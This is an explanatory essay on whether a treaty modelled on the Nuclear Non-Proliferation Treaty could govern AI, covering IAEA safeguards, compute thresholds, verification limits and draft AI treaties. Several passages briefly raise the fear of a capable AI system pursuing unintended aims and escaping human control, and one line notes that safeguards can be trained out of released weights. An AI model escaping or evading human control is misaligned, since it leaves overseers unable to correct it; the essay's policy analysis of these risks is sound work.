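# Could a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty govern AI development?

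## What is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what would a version for AI copy?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Most of its members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check that they keep the promise. In return, they may use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, with help from states that already have it, and the members with nuclear weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded about a decade before the treaty.

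Some people worried about artificial intelligence see this arrangement as a possible model. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear weapons, discussed that line in the magazine Asterisk. Judging the comparison requires looking at the treaty's actual terms, because several are weaker than its reputation suggests.

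### The treaty's terms

The treaty grew out of a fear that every country able to build nuclear weapons would do so. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent that, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into two classes by a cutoff date. Its text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists the five that qualify: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state,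 even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

The treaty's central promises are in Article I, where the five nuclear-weapon states agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them, and Article II, where the other members agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Neither article limits how many weapons the five may build. According to Robichaud in Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

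Article III obliges the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the declarations, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though all have volunteered some facilities for safeguards. Article III also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

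Article IV sets out the reward for joining the treaty. It affirms an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Because that right can include plants for enriching uranium, a state may come very close to building a weapon while staying within the rules.

Under Article VI, every party, including the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarmament. The article sets no deadline and no test of progress, and the other members have complained about this for decades. Parties meet every five years to review the treaty. The May 2026 meeting was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A dispute over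 Iran prevented agreement on the final text, but drafters had already weakened or removed much of its language on disarmament.

Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its exit in 2003, and Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The treaty was originally to last 25 years, after which the parties had to decide on its future. In 1995 they made it permanent.

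Membership is close to universal. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal is still legally disputed. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. South Sudan has no known nuclear ambitions, but the other three have nuclear weapons. Together with North Korea and the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, they make up the world's nine nuclear-armed countries. To join, the three would have to give up their arsenals and open all their nuclear material to inspection, as South Africa did in 1991, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

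### How inspectors check the promise

A nuclear explosive needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and obtaining either is much harder than designing and assembling the bomb. Both materials are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. The IAEA therefore follows the material, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains. This is complicated by the overlap between civilian and military routes. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can be rearranged to enrich it for weapons, and reactors produce plutonium as they run.

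Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a single template. The state first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. It also supplies the building plans, which inspectors compare with the real building during and after construction. Facilities on the state's list are called declared sites, and any that the state keeps off the list are undeclared.

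Operators of declared sites then keep accounts of their material, much as a bank does of its cash, and the basic sum is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material a plant counts should match its records, give or take measurement error. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and counts 540 kg at the end. It should have 550 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. That would be serious, because the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one weapon. Critics think these quantities are too high and estimate that a weapon could need between an eighth and a half as much.

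Inspectors visit to check whether a state's records match its nuclear material. They count and weigh containers, point radiation detectors at them and send samples to laboratories. They cannot measure everything precisely, so they choose containers at random. If a state has taken a little material from 50 cans out of 1,000, an inspector who tests 45 cans at random has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 50. Raising the chance to 99 per cent takes about 90 cans. The IAEA has settled on a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

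Seals and cameras spare inspectors from recounting all the material at every visit. Inspectors put counted material into containers whose seals show any tampering, and leave cameras running in the storage area. If the seals are intact and the footage shows nobody at the containers, the earlier count still stands. Inspections are typically one, three or twelve months apart, depending on the material, with the aim of noticing that material is missing before a state could turn it into a bomb. Critics say modern centrifuges have made some of these intervals too long. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, which is small for a system of that reach.

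The IAEA's record at declared sites is good. Baker found no case, in about 50 years, of a state trying to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under a comprehensive agreement. States that wanted a bomb pursued it at other sites. Article III covers all material in a state's peaceful activities, wherever it is, but the agreements gave the IAEA very limited means of looking for anything a state had not declared. They were designed to catch diversion from known civilian plants, and the agency has only the powers that states consent to give it.

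Iraq had signed the treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared sites, but it came close to building a weapon at secret ones. Their discovery around the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the gap in inspections. The IAEA also learned in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model for a second agreement to supplement the first.

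A state with an Additional Protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, its factories for centrifuges, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go to any other location in the country and wipe surfaces with a cloth, since stray particles of uranium or plutonium can reveal past nuclear work. A state may say it cannot provide access to such a location, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means. To know where to ask, the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker considers irreplaceable.

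The protocol is voluntary, and by the IAEA's count 144 states had one in force at the end of June 2025. A table of the IAEA's findings for 2024, compiled by Japan's atomic energy research agency, JAEA, shows how much the difference matters. For 75 states, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 92 non-nuclear-weapon states, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, and for 15 more, under an older and lighter arrangement, it drew no conclusion. Nobody has yet caught a state building a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under an Additional Protocol. That may mean the protocol deters states from trying, but few states determined to build a bomb have tested it.

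### How developers make and run an AI model

Proponents of a treaty on AI want to prevent several dangers. Baker lists military escalation, disinformation, terrorism and large-scale accidents. Others fear above all that a very capable system will pursue aims its makers did not intend and escape human control. In 2023, prominent AI experts endorsed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, adds the danger of an arms race, in which major powers come to see the most capable models as a matter of national security and confront each other over them.

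Inspectors might count the equipment used to make such a model. Developers use AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. A developer installs thousands of them in a data centre and links them with fast cables so they can work on one problem together. Twenty thousand recent chips and their cooling draw about 30 megawatts, as much as a small town.

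The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. The training run is the computation that produces the finished weights. The model predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a passage of text, and the chips measure the error and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as programming problems, adjusting the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

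A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in the main stage of training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights, D the number of text fragments and C the compute, counted in arithmetic operations. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion fragments, needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A single chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take some 1,900 years over it. Twenty thousand such chips need five weeks. This is why a large training run normally means a large building full of chips.

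Running the finished model, called inference, takes only about 2 × N operations for each fragment of text the model reads or writes. A handful of chips can therefore run one copy, though a company serving millions of users needs many copies. The same chips can be used for training and inference. The weights are stored as a file. At two bytes each, 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the training.

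### Why most proposals would monitor compute

A treaty could in principle regulate what a model can do or how it behaves, but nobody can yet determine either reliably from its weights. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, methods for understanding the inner workings of advanced models are too weak to prove anything about them to another party. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, so the remaining option is to regulate the chips used to develop AI.

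The board gave five reasons for basing verification on compute. First, advanced AI requires it, and the compute used to train leading models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Second, it is detectable, since large clusters take up space and use electricity. Third, governments can withhold it, because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects. Fourth, inspectors can measure it. Fifth, few firms control its supply, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

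Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Chip-making is concentrated today, but governments that resent American export controls on chips have a strong motive to change that, and the board itself conceded that the power to exclude others from compute makes it contested. Big clusters are the easiest to detect. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute limit grows looser every year unless someone lowers it. Compute is therefore a less stable proxy for the AI capabilities that proponents worry about than plutonium is for bombs.

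### The parts an AI version could copy

The core of the NPT is a restriction. Its counterpart in most draft AI treaties is a compute threshold, above which a training run or a cluster of chips must be declared, monitored or banned. Baker sketched a mild form, in which a run with high-risk features would need advance approval from an independent safety auditor. A compute threshold might need revision every year, so the NPT's amendment process would be a poor model. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board, and the treaty has never been amended.

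The nuclear sequence of declaring, counting and inspecting carries over fairly directly to chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board described a version in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power confirm the notice before they supply it. Baker concluded from the IAEA's history that strong inspection systems have all grown out of weak ones, so states should set up an incomplete system early and tighten it when there is the political will. Tightening nuclear inspections took about three decades and the shock of Iraq, and there may be less time to do the same for AI.

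States would receive a reward for accepting restrictions. Under the NPT, the reward is civilian nuclear technology. For AI, it could be chips, access to advanced models or a share of the income from them. The board's brief includes a simple version, in which only certified developers from participating countries could get large amounts of compute.

The NPT offers little to copy on penalties because its text names none. The IAEA can stop its technical assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend a member's privileges. Beyond that, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto, and governments decide what to do. The agency's board reported Iran to the Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). Any deterrent force the regime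 has comes from sanctions, alliances and the threat of military action, all outside the treaty.

Finally, an AI treaty could copy the NPT's unequal membership, for instance by separating states whose companies had trained a model above some threshold by a certain date from all the rest. Today that would put the United States and China on the privileged side. The NPT's drafters accepted such a division because the nuclear powers would not have joined on other terms, and they offered everyone else the disarmament pledge in Article VI as compensation. After half a century of experience with that pledge, states asked to stay permanently behind in AI would probably want something firmer, such as binding limits on the leaders' training runs.

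## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

Nuclear technology and AI both have military and civilian uses, both depend on expensive equipment, and both make rival states afraid of falling behind. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s for lessons that might apply to AI. They also listed many differences between the two technologies. A few would make a treaty on AI easier, but most would make it harder.

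The comparison holds best for scarce inputs, with chips taking the place of enriched uranium and plutonium. Baker points out that fewer suppliers control the chips than control uranium and the equipment for processing it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the circuits on the most advanced chips. However, physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given model needs. A developer can also use fewer chips and run them for longer.

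Nuclear work is easier to detect than AI development. Uranium enrichment can be revealed by stray particles, and Baker found no obvious AI equivalent. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and a network of about 300 sensor stations can detect it. Outsiders have no such sign to tell them when a model in training becomes able to help design a pathogen, and its developers may find out only when they test it.

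Moving from civilian to harmful use is also quicker with AI than with nuclear material. A state with a stock of reactor fuel still has to enrich it further or extract plutonium from it, then build a device, which takes time and equipment. A model that finds security holes for a bank to fix can find the same holes for a thief. Anyone who has the model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

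AI has far more civilian value than nuclear technology had when governments first tried to control nuclear technology in the 1940s. The economic value of atomic energy was unclear then, whereas companies around the world already use AI, so any restriction on AI means giving up more economic benefits.

Governments built the first nuclear bombs, but private companies develop the leading AI models. This could help a treaty, because companies have to obey the law wherever they do business. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that even places without leading AI firms can fine Google billions of dollars. But they doubt that governments will leave the technology to companies for long. Private ownership is not in itself an obstacle to inspection, since the IAEA already inspects many privately owned nuclear plants.

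The diplomats of 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that governments may have to decide how to control a new technology before they have seen such a demonstration of the harm it can do.

### Copying and catching up

Unlike a state that gives away a bomb, a developer that publishes a model's weights still has the model, and so does everyone who downloads it. Several companies publish weights, and their open-weight models compete with closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

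Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of benchmark tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 had come out two to six months after a closed model of the same standard. By comparison, the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

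Other measurements show longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI estimates the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the private results may be more accurate. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

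A treaty would have to account for how companies behind the leaders catch up. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If this were the main route, the leaders could slow the spread by guarding access to their models. Moonshot attributes its progress to its own improvements in model design. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, sided with Moonshot because Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. The timing is suggestive at best, since defences can fail and a company can use both methods.

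The strongest open-weight models come from China and the United States, the two countries most likely to have a privileged position under an NPT-style treaty. A promise not to pass the technology on, like the one in Article I, would therefore restrict their own companies first.

### Why inspectors could enter nuclear plants

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) draws on the history of arms control to identify distinguishability and integration as the two features of a technology that make a treaty possible.

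Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how much military and civilian production overlap, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert it. A battleship has armour and large guns that no cargo ship carries, but a military drone may look exactly like a commercial one. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating.

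Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Aircraft are highly integrated, while long-range rockets are used for a few specialised purposes. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector learns about things unrelated to compliance. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed models might also see how the country builds its other drones and where it could make more in wartime. States then face a transparency-security trade-off, because the access that proves compliance can also expose secrets.

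Vaynman and Volpe applied these two measures to 24 technologies, which they say cover every kind of weapon and weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. Because some technologies changed over time, they counted 29 episodes.

| | Niche | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, but relied on their own intelligence or kept inspections narrow. |
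| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology after 1953 and space technology after 1970. Almost no agreements. |

A treaty can become possible when a weapon becomes easier to distinguish from similar civilian technology, as happened with ballistic missiles. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on these missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads. The Americans could now tell them apart from a distance, so they dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

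Space technology moved in the opposite direction. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and commercial shipping relied on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. At one point the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

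Civilian and military enrichment look alike, so the NPT needed inspectors inside the plants. States could accept them because an inspector with full access to a reactor learns very little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology. They also saw a benefit in inspections, which would remove a reason for Moscow to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

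### Why AI may be in the "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look the same from outside, so inspectors would need to examine their inner workings. States will refuse to allow this because the same methods will be used in weapons, logistics and commerce.

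Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to manage behaviour instead of capabilities. States might, for example, agree never to let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon, without limiting what anyone builds. Other states would watch for the effects of forbidden actions and would not need to inspect anyone's computers. Vaynman and Volpe concede that states could then respond only after the damage is done. This approach would therefore do little about the danger many treaty supporters fear most, an AI system that permanently escapes human control.

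The article's forecast for AI rests on less evidence than its account of the past. The forecast appears in the conclusion, and AI is not one of the 24 technologies studied. The selection rules exclude components such as microprocessors, along with technologies that merely improve other weapons. According to the article, most of the excluded technologies would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no international agreement has limited them, but states also had little to gain from doing so. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and one of them, biotechnology, did lead to a treaty, although a poorly verified one.

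The main reply is that inspectors could check chips instead of software. If a treaty capped every training run above a certain size, nobody would have to decide whether a model was military or civilian. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that a flat limit on computing power is easier to verify than a rule that separates good uses from bad. But inspectors would still have to tell a large training run from inference, and a flat limit would cause economic harm by stopping useful civilian models along with dangerous ones.

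Baker proposes to protect secrets by building mechanisms into the chips that let inspectors check compliance without seeing the data or the model. If engineers can make these mechanisms private, secure and affordable, Baker argues, the remaining concerns would be no worse than those that states accepted in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

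Inspecting chips therefore deals with much of the detection problem, at least for large training runs, but solving the disclosure problem depends on engineering that Baker treated as unfinished in 2023. A data centre can hold both a bank's records and a defence ministry's simulations, which makes it much more sensitive than a reactor. Governments could reduce the risk of exposing such data by requiring the largest training runs to use separate buildings from other computing, much as missiles became easier to control once they stopped sharing launch sites with space rockets.

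The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Governments agreed to an intrusive inspection system even though chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy and companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. However, chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, and AI's role is unlikely to stay that narrow.

### Four ways to control AI between states

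Emery-Xu and colleagues compare four regimes for AI that could shift the balance of military power. The one closest to the NPT is non-proliferation with norms of use, which they call NPT+. A small club of states keeps the technology, agrees on rules for using it and compensates other states, for instance by letting them use the club's models over the internet without receiving the weights. Strong states would find this relatively easy to accept because it preserves their lead and spares them intrusive inspections. Cheating by outsiders would also matter less, just as the tenth state to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power less than the first. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible multilateral option.

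Verifiable limits would restrict development in every country, including the leading ones. Governments could enforce the limits themselves or let an international body refuse permission for large training runs. Inspectors would need to discover a violation early enough for other states to stop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that a cap could hold many competitors level just short of a breakthrough, where each would be strongly tempted to cheat.

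An international monopoly would place the most advanced AI development in a single international organisation. The idea dates from 1946, when a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed it for atomic energy. The committee had concluded that inspections alone could not provide security between rival nations, so it wanted an international authority to control all uranium and thorium, starting with the mines. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations that June, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union replied within days with the Gromyko Plan, which would have banned atomic weapons before settling the system of control.

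The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that growing mistrust, conflicting interests around the world and other causes were more than enough to explain the failure. An organisation with a monopoly on AI would control advanced chips instead of uranium. It would need to monitor less of what states compute, because they would lack the chips for a forbidden training run, but states would have to surrender much more sovereignty. Any country that gained control of the organisation would hold enormous power.

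The last possibility is hegemony, in which one state or company gets so far ahead that it can impose its own terms. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this outcome realistic and think it raises the most serious ethical concerns. It requires a lead that rivals cannot close. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, which gives little sign of such a lead, although outsiders cannot see how far ahead the unreleased models are.

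### Have major powers ever given up a technology like this?

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that verifiable limits would work, because they find no clear precedent. They list about 40 arms control agreements since 1868 and argue that major powers did not use any of them to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

They consider three apparent exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them, when nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew when they began to look viable.

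The pattern is real, but "substitute" is a loose term, and a historian can find a substitute for almost any weapon that states have limited. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is harder to explain this way, because it capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, which were central to the power of the states that signed it. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the treaty but do not discuss it. It is only a partial counterexample, since it restricted the number and size of ships without stopping naval development, and it broke down in the 1930s. It is still relevant to AI, because a compute threshold would also be a limit on size.

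The list also understates how much inspection the great powers have accepted. For the two START treaties that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, it mentions only national technical means, the satellites and other monitoring that a state carries out alone. Both treaties also provided for on-site inspections, as Baker describes. The treaties did not require either side to give up nuclear weapons, but they let a rival's inspectors into some of the world's most sensitive military sites.

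AI might differ from other powerful technologies in that a system its developers cannot control would endanger the country that built it, much as a biological weapon can infect the army that uses it. A government that believed this would have less to lose from a ban. But governments may be difficult to persuade, because the risk of an AI accident is harder to picture than the effects of a bomb.

### Who would be allowed to keep advanced AI?

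AI has no public event like a nuclear explosion that could determine which states may keep it. A cutoff based on the largest training runs would favour the United States and China. Britain might also claim a place, since Emery-Xu and colleagues found that virtually all the major AI firms were American, Chinese or British. A rule based on control of the chip supply would favour Taiwan and the Netherlands, which would otherwise be among the "have-nots". Both could obstruct a treaty that ignored their interests.

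Open-weight models complicate the division further. A country without an AI industry can already download a model that is months behind the best. Under a treaty, it would keep that model but lose the right to develop a better one, and it might lose access to future open-weight releases. Emery-Xu and colleagues think some inequality is unavoidable under NPT+, and they expect resistance from excluded states and from companies that want to sell to those states. Guaranteed access to the benefits of AI could help, but only if states can share those benefits without sharing the dangerous inputs. If an ordinary economy needs the same chips as a dangerous training run, restricting the chips may be impossible.

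Even a treaty that kept all other countries out would leave the leading AI countries free to race each other. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, extra warheads added little to their security, which made it easier to agree on limits. For AI, Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which greater capability would stop bringing a strategic advantage.

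Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would be enough only if the risks level off. That could happen if developers learned to build reliable systems and had little to gain from riskier ones. If developers could still gain an advantage by cutting corners on safety, non-proliferation would reduce the number of competitors without making the remaining ones more careful. The most capable systems are likely to appear first in the United States or China, so a treaty meant to prevent a loss of control would have to limit development there too.

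## What would the treaty limit?

Several people have drafted treaties that would limit AI development in every country, including the United States and China. Most of the drafts ban or supervise training runs above a stated number of operations. A rule that applied only to released models would miss those that companies keep to themselves. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published charts that included three unreleased models. The newest was well ahead of Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

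### The thresholds in the drafts

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

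10²⁴ operations would train a model with 20 billion weights on about 8 trillion fragments of text, by the rule of thumb in the first section. Leading developers had passed that level by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms would shrink any safety margin. They note that the Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below existing levels and made its members scrap dozens of large warships.

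By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The MIRI agreement would let people keep using these models but would cap further training of them at 10²³ operations, so that nobody could greatly improve them.

The agreement also covers chips that are not being used for training. A cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this limit. States would have 120 days to register their clusters and would then update the register every 90 days.

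The treaty would allow exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, each with a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every supervised run in writing, and developers could use only training techniques on an approved list.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numerical limits but spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the treaty's agency does not respond to an application within 30 days, the training run can go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. Exceptions need a two-thirds vote.

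Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an earlier draft treaty in 2023. It too bans models above 10²⁴ operations, and it requires developers to show that they follow safety rules from 10²¹ upwards. The ban covers possessing and using a model as well as developing it, so read literally, it would outlaw the dozens of existing models that the MIRI agreement leaves in use, including copies on people's own computers. The draft also forbids human-level AI regardless of compute, but an inspector would find "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" hard to apply.

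*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses a much weaker agreement as a test case for inspections. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let each other monitor it. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, gives no figure for the threshold. Both countries could still train models of any size, but neither would be surprised by the other's. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible if neither government expects a small lead to last.

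| | Banned | Allowed under supervision | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴; further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Training from 10²² to 10²⁴, with American and Chinese approval | Training below 10²² |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | The same | The same range, with the agency's approval or 30 days of silence | The same |
| Miotti and Wasil | Developing, possessing or using a model above 10²⁴; any human-level AI | Models from 10²¹ to 10²⁴, with proof of safeguards | Models below 10²¹ |
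| Daley | Undeclared or unmonitored runs above an agreed size | Declared runs of any size | Runs below the agreed size |

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that independent auditors can check.

The three drafts with a cap resemble the NPT less than their references to it suggest. They apply the same limit to every member, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The MIRI agreement gives the United States and China extra power over the rules, but no right to train larger models than anyone else.

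Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, stays closer to the NPT in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). He proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls to stop advanced chips from spreading. Countries would regulate training through their own laws, and an international agency would harmonise and monitor those laws. The leading countries would have to concede less than under a cap, but the agreement would restrain them only as far as their own laws did.

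### Why a fixed threshold decays

A fixed limit on operations loosens as algorithms and training data improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C₀ operations today will after t years take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year, from earlier research. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about six. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmark tests on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests, and used the results to estimate how fast efficiency was improving. The difference between three and six adds up quickly for a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today:

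| Years from now | Operations needed, if efficiency improves sixfold a year | If it improves threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After a little over two and a half years at the sixfold rate, a developer could train an equally capable model without exceeding a 10²⁴ limit. At the threefold rate, this would become possible after a little over four years.

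The limit on unregistered clusters would also become less effective over time. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is too slow to be much use to a cheat. After two years of sixfold annual improvement in training efficiency, the same chips could reach the same capability in about three weeks.

These rates may not continue under a treaty, because past improvements came from companies that could test their ideas at full scale, which a cap would prevent. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

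Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Negotiators who relied on those estimates could set a threshold too high to cover the models they are worried about, so they would need the companies' own figures.

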